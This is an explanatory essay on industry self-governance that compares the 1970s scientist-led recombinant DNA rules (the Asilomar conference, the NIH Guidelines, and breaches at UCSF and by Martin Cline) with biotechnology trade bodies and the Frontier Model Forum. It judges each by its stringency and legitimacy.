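# Industry consortia as self-governance in biotechnology and AI

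## What industry self-governance is and how it can be judged

In industry self-governance, firms make and run the rules for their own activity, with or without state backing. A company's private quality manual does not usually count. In *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the law-and-economics literature, Ogus (1997) limits the legal meaning of "self-regulation" to collective constraints that do not come directly from government and that produce results firms would not reach by acting alone in the market. Such schemes now cover matters as different as food safety and dolphin protection.

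Researchers can govern themselves too. On 26 July 1974 eleven scientists, including the biochemist Paul Berg and James Watson, published a letter in the journal *Science* in which they put off certain genetic experiments and asked colleagues everywhere to do the same. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most capable AI models. Unlike the scientists, who began by suspending some of their own work, the companies began with an organisation and a programme of research, best practices and information sharing, according to the joint announcement in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*.

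Can governance that starts inside firms be as strict and as widely accepted as governance that starts among scientists? Strictness and acceptance are different, so a sensible comparison between a 1970s laboratory rule and an AI company's policy requires a definition of each.

### The technologies

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting segments from the genetic material of different organisms and joining them, usually so that a bacterium will copy the product as it multiplies. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) lists early experiments, including one in which frog DNA kept replicating after it was put into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the worry that the same technique might give a harmless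 microbe resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make a toxin.

Gene synthesis companies make DNA without cutting it from an organism. A customer sends the sequence as a text file, machines build short strands of it chemically, and the company assembles the strands and ships the finished gene. Before shipping, the company can check what the sequence could do and who wants it.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write, program and answer questions across many fields. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines it, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, on either standard benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The threshold therefore rises as better models come into wide use.

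### Four kinds of body

A trade association represents an industry's interests to government and the public, and it need not set rules for its members. American biotechnology companies ran one, the Industrial Biotechnology Association, from 1981 to 1993. An industry consortium is a body that firms found, fund and direct to pursue a shared task. In the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, for example, gene synthesis companies work on a common protocol for screening orders. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that sets and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a government agency that can overrule it. In American finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine brokers and bar them from the trade, and it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a scientist-led regime, researchers begin the rules and largely draft them, even if a public funder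 enforces them later. An example is the guidelines for recombinant DNA research that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued in 1976.

In practice people use these labels loosely. On the day the Frontier Model Forum launched, Confino (2023) called it a "trade organization" in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*. The Forum calls itself an industry-supported non-profit and says that it does not lobby. Its tax status is the one American law gives to business leagues, including trade associations, so Confino's term was reasonable. But member firms pay for the Forum, their representatives make up its operating board, and its mandates are shared tasks, which makes "industry consortium" the better description.

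Ogus sets out two scales, and where a body stands on them matters more than what it is called. The first is autonomy from government. At one end, a group has sole control over its rules. At the other, a minister or public authority must approve them. In between, representatives of the public take part but do not have the final say. The second is legal force. Some rules carry legal penalties, some are codes that apply unless a firm can show that it met the same goal another way, and others rely on ostracism or goodwill alone. A body's autonomy does not determine the force of its rules, since a private group may punish its members severely while a code approved by a minister may be optional.

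### Stringency

Stringency is how much a regime constrains the people or firms under it. Much of the useful research on it concerns voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats such a programme as a club whose members take on costly obligations and in return share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. This view suggests five questions about any regime: whom do the rules bind, what do they require that members would not do anyway, who checks compliance, what happens to violators, and do the rules tighten or loosen over time?

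*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, concludes that voluntary self-regulation sets minimum standards only for those who sign up. The paper lists three groups that it does not cover: providers that stay outside, companies that run a model on their own machines, and anyone who adapts a model with open weights (the numbers a model learns in training, published for all to download). Stricter rules make membership more burdensome and may attract fewer members, but if everybody joins, membership does little to help outsiders identify the leaders. A long membership list is therefore weak evidence that self-governance works. The share of the dangerous activity that takes place within the membership would be a better measure.

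The second question is the hardest to answer, since firms may promise only what they were already doing. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), call improvement beyond that baseline the fundamental test of a voluntary programme. They applied this test to ISO 14001, an international standard under which a facility reviews its environmental practices, names the people responsible and plans how to correct problems. Setting up such a system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified plants among some 3,700 in the United States that were subject to the Clean Air Act. They controlled for each plant's past record and tried to account for the possibility that well-run plants were more likely to join. They found that certified plants complied with government regulations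 better than they would have without joining.

That is a real effect, though obeying existing law more often is a fairly modest kind of improvement. The method also needs thousands of plants, and only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, too few for that sort of regression. The remaining option is to compare each firm's conduct with what it did before it joined and with what comparable outsiders do, which gives a rougher answer.

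Potoski and Prakash describe three "swords" against members who benefit from a scheme's good name without doing the required work: external audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions. Under ISO 14001, a firm may audit itself and declare that it complies, although the standard's sponsor strongly encourages third-party audits. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared the design rules of more than 400 programmes, found that the rules vary considerably, and that weak monitoring and enforcement leave firms room to shirk even under demanding standards. A comparison of written rules cannot show how often firms shirk.

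An audit that carries no penalty relies on embarrassment to make firms comply. Where embarrassment is not enough, firms are tempted to free-ride, benefiting from the reputation or safety that others' restraint produces without restraining themselves. Penalties can also come from outside the self-regulatory body. In the studies of advertising that Ogus reviews, self-regulators became aggressive only when they saw a threat that public agencies would step in. What happens to a violator therefore depends partly on whether an outside authority could act if the self-regulator does not.

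Rules also change after the founding announcement. Sponsors with a reputation for strict standards can quietly dilute them, because a reputation tends to outlast the conduct that earned it. Potoski and Prakash note that outsiders may be especially suspicious of industry associations on this point. Members have the opposite fear, that sponsors will tighten the standards once it has become hard to leave. So it matters who can amend the rules and how. A sensible regime relaxes its rules if experience shows that a danger was smaller than people feared, so the question about any loosening is whether it was driven by evidence about the danger or by the members' convenience.

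### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the accepted right of a body to set rules. In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman defined it as a general perception that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some shared system of norms and beliefs, and many later papers repeat his definition. Legitimacy in this sense depends on the audience, so investors may see a body as legitimate even if the people who live next to the factory do not.

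Political scientists have also asked what would justify that acceptance. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that legitimacy gives people a reason to comply with a rule that goes against their interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. He identifies two sources of legitimacy in modern democracies. Input legitimacy, government by the people, comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, government for the people, comes from policies that solve their common problems. His account implies that the need for legitimacy rises with the stakes. Few people question a committee's right to set paper sizes, but a rule about who may buy the DNA of a dangerous virus affects life and liberty, so its makers will have to justify their right to set it.

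*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) uses the term "throughput legitimacy" for the quality of the process that turns demands into policies, and judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Scholars often assume that good results can offset limited participation, or the reverse. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) argues that good procedure can't make up for poor results or limited participation, though bad procedure can cast doubt on both results and participation. A consortium that keeps careful minutes but includes no outside voices and has no effect on safety therefore gains very little legitimacy from its record-keeping.

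Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, and it is less clear who "the people" are for an industry body, which has members rather than citizens. Stephen Maurer, a public-policy scholar, proposes consumers in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that in an industry of a few large firms, customers can abandon a brand overnight over an issue such as sustainable fishing, so executives try to please them much as politicians try to please voters. He adds that firms can earn legitimacy by making it easier for consumers to monitor them and by giving outside advocacy groups real power over a standard. The argument suits consumer goods such as tuna, but it is weaker where the harm falls on people who are not customers, as it would if a pathogen escaped. Critics of self-regulation have long objected most to private rules that affect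 third parties.

Allowing for that difficulty, one can apply the theory to private bodies by asking four questions. The first, on participation, is who helps to make the rules and which of the people they affect have no part in it. The second, on openness, is whether outsiders can read the rules, follow how the body reached them and learn which members comply. The third, on independence, is who appoints and pays the people who judge a firm's conduct, and whether they could reach a finding that the firm would hate. Ogus quotes the view that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset", where capture means that an industry controls its own regulator. The fourth, on results, is whether the body has reduced the harm it exists to reduce.

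One body can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) examines the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body responsible for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Letting anyone contribute to the protocol may raise the foundation's input legitimacy, but capping the number of top-tier members and restricting who sits on the governing board may lower it. The paper makes no claim about results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades each arrangement separately on six dimensions, including legitimacy and accountability, as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Separate grades are more useful than a total, which would let a well-attended consultation offset a missing audit.

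A self-governance regime can be strict and still lack legitimacy. Suppose that four companies make all of a country's powerful lasers. They agree that every laser must have an automatic shut-off, inspect one another's factories unannounced, and cut off parts to any firm that cheats. But nobody outside the four had a say, the rulebook is secret, and the required shut-off is a design that smaller rivals cannot afford. The rivals and the workers who use the lasers therefore have little reason to accept the companies' right to impose these rules.

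Now suppose the four companies hand the job to an assembly of laser operators, small manufacturers and eye surgeons, with an independent chair and public minutes. After a year of hearings, the assembly adopts a warning label that all four companies already print, and no one checks whether they keep printing it. Nearly everybody accepts the assembly's right to make the rule, but the rule does not constrain anyone. That acceptance may not last, because legitimacy also depends on results. If operators keep injuring their eyes, the assembly will not keep its legitimacy for long, even with public minutes.

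## Scientists' rules for recombinant DNA, 1974–1983

Biologists began to restrain recombinant DNA research three years before they announced a pause. In 1970 Paul Berg of Stanford suggested that his graduate student Janet Mertz splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, into a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971. Her classmates and instructors feared that the bacteria might copy harmful genes and pass them on, and one instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment. Berg dropped it. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's history for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, begins with this episode.

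The worry came back in 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that gene splicing in bacteria worked. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids that summer voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the Academy asked Berg to chair a committee. The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 and published its letter in July.

### The pause

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the committee asked for a pause on two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. Type 2 would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria, roughly what Berg had planned for Mertz. The committee did not ask for a pause on splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but it warned against doing so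 lightly, because animal cells often carry sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would prevent some worthwhile experiments. Boyer and Cohen both signed, so the scientists who gave up this work included those best placed to do it. The committee also involved a government agency from the start by asking the director of NIH to set up an advisory body that would study the hazards and write guidelines.

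Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of the voluntary pause, and the National Library of Medicine calls it "universally observed". But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a violation could have gone undetected. The pause was also easier to accept than a permanent rule because it lasted only about seven months and was planned to end with an international meeting.

### From Asilomar to the Guidelines

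That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. The participants decided that most work could resume if each experiment had safeguards proportionate to its estimated danger, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do for now. The organisers revised the conference statement to reflect the votes and later written comments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published it that June as *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, to guide individual scientists until national bodies wrote their own codes.

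NIH had meanwhile created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which first met immediately after Asilomar. The RAC proposed the conference's recommendations as interim rules, and NIH accepted them. A subcommittee under David Hogness, one of the signatories of the 1974 letter, then drafted guidelines, which the full committee revised at Woods Hole in July 1975. NIH received critical letters, mostly from people who thought the draft was too lax, and a second subcommittee, under the biophysicist Elizabeth Kutter, wrote a new one. In December the RAC compared the three versions and voted on them item by item. After a public meeting in February 1976 and further discussion with the RAC, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

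The NIH guidelines set stricter conditions for research than Asilomar's recommendations, as NIH (1976) stated on the day the guidelines were released. The drafters had very little data and relied largely on votes to judge the hazards, which they wrote could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon".

### Matching safeguards to experiments

The Guidelines relied on two sorts of barrier and required both for every experiment, so that one could catch a failure of the other.

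Physical containment, the rooms and working habits that keep organisms in, had four levels:

- **P1** was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. Staff could even draw up liquids by mouth through a cotton-plugged pipette, although the Guidelines preferred a mechanical device.
- **P2** ruled out mouth pipetting, eating and smoking in the work area. Procedures that throw up a lot of fine droplets had to take place in a safety cabinet or similar equipment, and children under 12 could not enter.
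- **P3** called for controlled access and for air that flows into the laboratory and never back out to the corridor. All work with open vessels went into safety cabinets.
- **P4** was a sealed building or an isolated zone of one, of the kind that houses the most dangerous natural germs. Workers changed all their clothes on the way in, showered on the way out, and handled material through the gloves of a gas-tight cabinet.

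Biological containment relied on organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, as the host. They inserted the foreign gene using a vector, usually a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome) or a virus that infects bacteria. The lowest level, EK1, was K-12 with a vector that could not easily move to other bacteria. K-12 does not normally settle in the human bowel, though it stays alive while passing through. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the host, the vector or both, for instance by making the bacterium depend on unusual nutrients or die on contact with bile salts. Laboratory tests had to show that a gene on the vector would survive outside special conditions no more than once in 100 million times. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including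 humans or other primates. Only the NIH director could certify a system as EK2 or EK3, on the RAC's advice. By January 1977 he had certified a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted one for EK3.

NIH also had reason to think that escaped bacteria would die out, since foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that if an altered organism made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to one in a million after 207 generations. At one generation an hour, that is between eight and nine days. The argument fails if the new gene helps the organism survive, as an antibiotic-resistance gene does in a patient taking the antibiotic.

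The containment an experiment needed depended mainly on the source of the foreign DNA. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli* without knowing what each fragment does.

| Source of the DNA | Containment for a shotgun experiment |
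|---|---|
| Primates, adult tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Primates, embryonic tissue | P3 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, adult tissue | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants without known pathogens or toxins | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Primates rank highest because their genes are the most likely to work in a human body, and because their tissue may carry viruses that infect people. Embryonic tissue is less likely to have picked up such viruses. The bacteria ranked lowest already exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature, so an experiment is unlikely to produce a new combination.

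A laboratory that wants to copy the rat insulin gene in *E. coli* first checks the list of banned experiments. Neither rats nor insulin appear there, so the work may go ahead. Rats are classed among the "other mammals", so a shotgun experiment needs P3 (a room with inward airflow and safety cabinets) and EK2 (a weakened host and vector that the director has certified). Copying the gene from the rat's RNA requires the same levels, unless the copy is very pure. If the researchers purify the fragment until it makes up at least 99 per cent of the DNA by weight, and show that it contains no harmful genes, they may lower either the P level or the EK level by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once they have isolated and thoroughly characterised the bacteria that carry the gene, they can apply to NIH to use P2 with EK1.

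Six kinds of experiment were off limits whatever the precautions:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, or from cancer viruses of moderate risk
- deliberately transferring genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- altering plant diseases so that they would probably become more severe or infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
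- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if that could spoil a drug for medicine or farming
- growing more than 10 litres of an organism whose recombinant DNA makes a harmful product, unless the RAC granted an exception

The bans still covered much of the Type 1 work described in the 1974 letter. Most Type 2 experiments were allowed again, since researchers could now splice in DNA from many animal viruses at P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Britain issued its own code the same year and, by Singer's account, prohibited nothing outright, although it defined the lower physical containment levels somewhat more strictly.

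### Who checked, and what a violator could lose

Most of the responsibility fell on the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, who judged the hazard, chose the containment, trained the staff and reported accidents. The university had to set up a biohazards committee (later a biosafety committee), which certified to NIH every year that it had approved the facilities, procedures and people, and kept minutes that the public could inspect. The panel of scientists that reviewed a grant application for scientific merit also made its own estimate of the danger, and the RAC settled the cases that these panels could not. NIH staff could not award money unless the work conformed to the Guidelines and they had a signed memorandum of agreement on file. They also inspected every P4 facility, and others when they thought it necessary.

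The Guidelines were not law. At first they bound only NIH's own laboratories and the people it funded. NIH sent copies to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the Energy Research and Development Administration had said they would apply the Guidelines too. Each agency could then enforce them against anyone who took its money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that used their own money could choose whether to comply.

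On paper the rules were strict: they were expensive to follow and went well beyond normal practice, and a university biologist who lost federal grants could hardly keep a laboratory open. Checks on compliance were weaker because, below P4, they depended mostly on declarations by the investigator and on colleagues at the same university, all of whom had reasons to want the research to go ahead.

### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

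The first known breach involved the rat insulin gene. In mid-January 1977 the RAC gave provisional approval to a new plasmid, pBR322, which scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had built, but nobody was allowed to use it until the director certified it. News of the decision reached UCSF by telephone and spread between laboratories. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently took "approved" to mean "certified" and began to clone the insulin gene in pBR322. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, did the same with the gene for rat growth hormone.

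On 1 March an NIH official confirmed to Howard Goodman, one of the laboratory directors, that the plasmid had not been certified. William Rutter, the head of the department, discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. NIH certified a different vector on 18 April, and Ullrich used it to clone the gene again. At a press conference on 23 May, Rutter and Goodman announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene and did not mention the earlier attempt.

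The public learned of it on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade reported the story in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer with similar experiments. The Senate held hearings in November. UCSF and NIH both investigated, and the result was "no further action".

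Leniency was reasonable on safety grounds, because NIH certified pBR322 that July and Cook-Deegan judges that the replacement vector was the less safe of the two. The handling of the breach is harder to defend. Cook-Deegan calls the violation inadvertent at the start, but also writes that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid lacked certification, almost a month before he confirmed that the cloning had worked. The investigators probably did not look very hard, since a federal judge who decided a patent case over the gene in 1995 relied on facts that neither investigation had uncovered.

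Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had sat on the RAC, said openly that the dangers were imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found through a freedom of information request that NIH had no memorandum of agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules and that Harvard, NIH and Thomas shared the blame for the missing paper. His grants for recombinant DNA work were still frozen for five months during the investigation. Thomas was thus penalized more heavily for a missing form than UCSF was for using an uncertified plasmid. In both cases outsiders, a reporter and a campaign group, made the matter public.

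### Martin Cline's patients

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. One was in Israel and the other in Italy, but two sets of American rules still applied, and Cline broke both. The Guidelines covered any experiment with molecules that federal money had helped to make, and the federal regulations on human subjects covered researchers at his university wherever they worked.

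This time there were penalties. Cline resigned as chair of his department and lost several grants before they expired. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to every application for NIH money and to any proposal for work with recombinant DNA or human subjects. He could still apply, but any panel that considered him would read the report first.

Cook-Deegan considers the breach of the human-subjects rules much the more serious of the two breaches, which makes it harder to credit the recombinant DNA regime. The human-subjects rules were federal regulations with their own history, and scientists had not written them for themselves. The Guidelines' contribution came later. In 1984 the RAC set up a working group on human gene therapy, which produced a document of more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing a trial, and the committee then reviewed the trials one by one.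 Its oversight of medicine therefore expanded after the scandal, when its laboratory rules had already become much looser.

### Why the rules loosened

The 1976 Guidelines set containment high at first, because the dangers were conjectural, and allowed it to be relaxed only when substantial new information justified it. NIH had to review the Guidelines at least once a year.

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and largely agreed that E. coli K-12 was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it carried. At NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested one of the original fears directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth and by injection. The mice did not catch the virus from bacteria that carried its DNA on a plasmid.

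The first major revision followed in December 1978. It exempted several classes of experiment, lowered the containment required for many others and let the NIH director waive the bans case by case. After that NIH amended the rules about every three months. In January 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest containment level. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and the geneticist Allan Campbell proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code. The RAC decided in 1982 to keep the Guidelines compulsory for federal grantees, but the revision that April replaced the remaining prohibitions with a requirement for special review. In 1983 NIH approved an experiment on frost damage that would release altered bacteria onto potato plants in California. Its 1976 rules had banned all such releases. A federal judge blocked the trial in 1984 because NIH had not properly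 assessed its environmental effects.

Most biologists say that they set the rules when they knew little about the risks, and that the rules were loosened as tests showed the risks to be much smaller than people had feared. Researchers have since used these methods in thousands of laboratories without a known epidemic from a recombinant organism, which strongly supports that account.

Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the RAC from 1978 to 1981, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had narrowed the dispute early on to technical questions of laboratory safety, which fell within their own expertise. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), held that the relaxation of the rules owed much to pressure from scientists, and later from industry, and that its supporters drew broader conclusions than their evidence justified. Participants at the Falmouth meeting mainly considered whether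 K-12 could start an epidemic. They did not settle what might happen with other hosts, or to laboratory workers exposed daily.

Scientists wanted relief. James Watson, another signatory, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", and in 1977 Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues, according to the history magazine Distillations. Scientists were also afraid of Congress. By March 1977 members had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. People in Washington assumed that one would pass, but none did. The large revision of December 1978 came as the threat of legislation was fading, so the timing fits Wright's account and the scientists' own equally well.

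The evidence justifies loosening the rules for K-12, which accounted for most of the experiments. It explains much less about why two senior scientists wanted to abolish compulsory rules for every organism, known or unknown, within five years of their introduction. Their motive was probably partly convenience. The RAC refused to go that far, which counts in the regime's favour.

### How far this was self-governance

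Between July 1974 and February 1975, scientists restrained themselves at the request of colleagues, whose disapproval was the only penalty for refusing. After that, the arrangement combined self-governance with public control. The Guidelines stood near the end of Ogus's scale of autonomy where a public authority must approve the rules, since Fredrickson could and did overrule the committee's draft. Scientists still did nearly everything else. In July 1976 the RAC's only member from outside the natural sciences was a professor of government, and wider public membership came later. Scientists also sat on the grant panels and ran most of the local committees. NIH existed to promote the research it was now policing, and it conceded in its environmental statement that its confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

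Scientists who thought the rules were nonsense, as Thomas did, nonetheless had to follow them to keep their grants. Professional opinion could not have forced them to. But the requirement covered only research that the government paid for. American policy on test-tube fertilisation suggests what happens without government funding. From 1980 the government in effect stopped funding such research, and clinics carried on with patients' fees and donations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had thereby given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

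The case of He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, showed how little professional norms can do without such enforcement. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, a change that their own children could inherit. At an international summit in Washington in December 2015, an organising committee led by Baltimore had declared such editing irresponsible until its safety was established and society broadly agreed to it, but the committee could not withdraw grants or revoke a licence. Several scientists abroad knew something of He's plans beforehand, and a few urged him to stop, much as Pollack had urged Berg, but He, unlike Berg, went ahead. Investigators in Guangdong province later reported that He had raised the money himself and used a forged ethics approval.

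When He defended his work at a second summit, in Hong Kong, Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. The university dismissed He in January 2019. On 30 December that year a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what they had done but carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted them of practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited human embryos a specific crime.

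## Biotechnology firms and the Industrial Biotechnology Association, 1976–1993

Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter asking colleagues to pause, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Eleven weeks later, NIH issued its Guidelines, which did not mention private industry. University biologists who broke them could lose their grants, but this penalty did not affect a company funded by investors.

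### Congress leaves the gap open

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to explore every way to make all researchers follow the NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA research. Ford responded by forming a committee of the federal agencies that funded the research or might regulate it. In 1977 the committee recommended a law to extend the Guidelines to private companies. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, counts more than a hundred witnesses at that year's hearings on recombinant DNA.

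Some of the bills would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risks, and others would have licensed laboratories. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that full committees approved S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House. But members disagreed about several provisions, and neither bill reached the floor. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much milder bill that would only have required people not covered by the Guidelines to tell the government what genetic engineering they were doing. Congress did not act on that bill either.

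Some cities and states set their own rules for recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that needed the two highest containment levels. It referred the question to a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Several other towns made the Guidelines compulsory, including Emeryville, California, home of Cetus, one of the earliest biotechnology companies. New York State and Maryland passed similar laws, so a company's legal duties depended partly on where it was located.

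### How a company could volunteer

In January 1980 NIH added a section called "Voluntary Compliance" to the Guidelines. A company that wanted to take part set up a biosafety committee like a university's, with at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community, and sent NIH its members' names. NIH checked that the membership met its requirements. The company could also register experiments and ask NIH to explain a rule or certify a new pairing of host and vector.

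Companies worried that anything they sent to a government agency would reach their competitors through a freedom of information request. The scheme let a company mark what it regarded as a trade secret, and NIH promised to consult the company before releasing the marked material. A company could also lend NIH its documents for a ruling on whether they would stay confidential. NIH kept them separate from its own files until it ruled, and the company could take them back if it didn't like the ruling.

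There was no penalty for breaking a promise to comply. By the middle of 1983, 51 companies had registered committees with NIH.

Johnson wrote in 1982 that most of industry had decided to comply. That may well be right, but NIH had no power to enter a company's laboratory to check. Talbot, himself an NIH official, reports 51 committees but does not say how many companies were doing the work, so his figure is not enough to work out what share of the industry had joined. In the same month that NIH opened the scheme, it moved most work with *E. coli* K-12 to the lowest containment level and stopped requiring many of the scientists who used K-12 to send it the details of their experiments. Companies that signed up after that were volunteering for rules that had become fairly easy to follow.

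### The 10-litre limit

One rule did hinder companies. University scientists seldom need more than a few litres of bacteria, but a company that sells what the bacteria make has to grow them in large tanks. The 1976 Guidelines set a 10-litre limit for organisms that made a harmful product, because the chance of an escape rises with the volume. A dense culture of *E. coli* holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so 10 litres hold about ten trillion. NIH's standard for its weakened strains was that only one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Even at that rate, a spill of all 10 litres would leave about 100,000 survivors, and a spill of 100 litres would leave about a million.

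The 1978 revision required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above 10 litres, whether or not the product was harmful. The best-known request for approval concerned human insulin. Diabetics then depended almost entirely on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, which manufacturers bought from the meat industry. Irving Johnson, who led research at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that Lilly had looked for alternatives because the supply was uncertain and the company expected demand to grow. Genentech and its academic partners had put the human insulin gene into K-12, and Lilly planned to manufacture the hormone.

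Lilly sent NIH a proposal to use bigger tanks, although no law required it to ask permission. The RAC reviewed the plan and recommended approval, which NIH gave. By then the committee had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to have a background in fields such as law, public health or the environment. NIH also approved proposals for growth hormone, interferon and the hormone somatostatin on the RAC's recommendation. In April 1980 NIH published recommendations on physical containment for large-scale work, which gave companies a written standard for designing their plants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lilly's insulin for sale in October 1982.

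This was the voluntary scheme at its best. Companies told a public committee what they planned to do and waited for an answer, which the law did not require. However, they had a practical reason to cooperate. A company cannot sell a drug without FDA approval, and the FDA had announced in December 1978 that it intended to propose its own rules on recombinant DNA. Lilly would have been unwise to seek approval for a product it had made in defiance of NIH. Talbot also mentions no request that NIH turned down, so it is hard to know how companies would have responded to a refusal.

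### A trade association in Washington

J. Leslie Glick, a biologist who was chief executive of the genetic engineering company Genex, helped start the Industrial Biotechnology Association (IBA) in 1981 and guided it for a time, according to The Scientist's *J. Leslie Glick* (1991). Ronald Cape, a co-founder of Cetus, was one of its early presidents, according to The Scientist's *Cape of Cetus Corp. on the NIH Budget and Competitiveness*. The IBA grew from about 100 member companies at the beginning of 1991 to 130 during the 1992 election campaign and 150 by January 1993.

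Companies ran the Industrial Biotechnology Association. The Pink Sheet's *Industrial Biotechnology Association* lists the officers for 1989–90. The chairman was the chief executive of Mycogen, an agricultural biotechnology company, and the vice chairman, secretary and treasurer came from Immunex, Merck and Calgene. All four also sat on the board. Richard Godown, the association's president, who usually spoke for it in the press, was the only officer not on the board.

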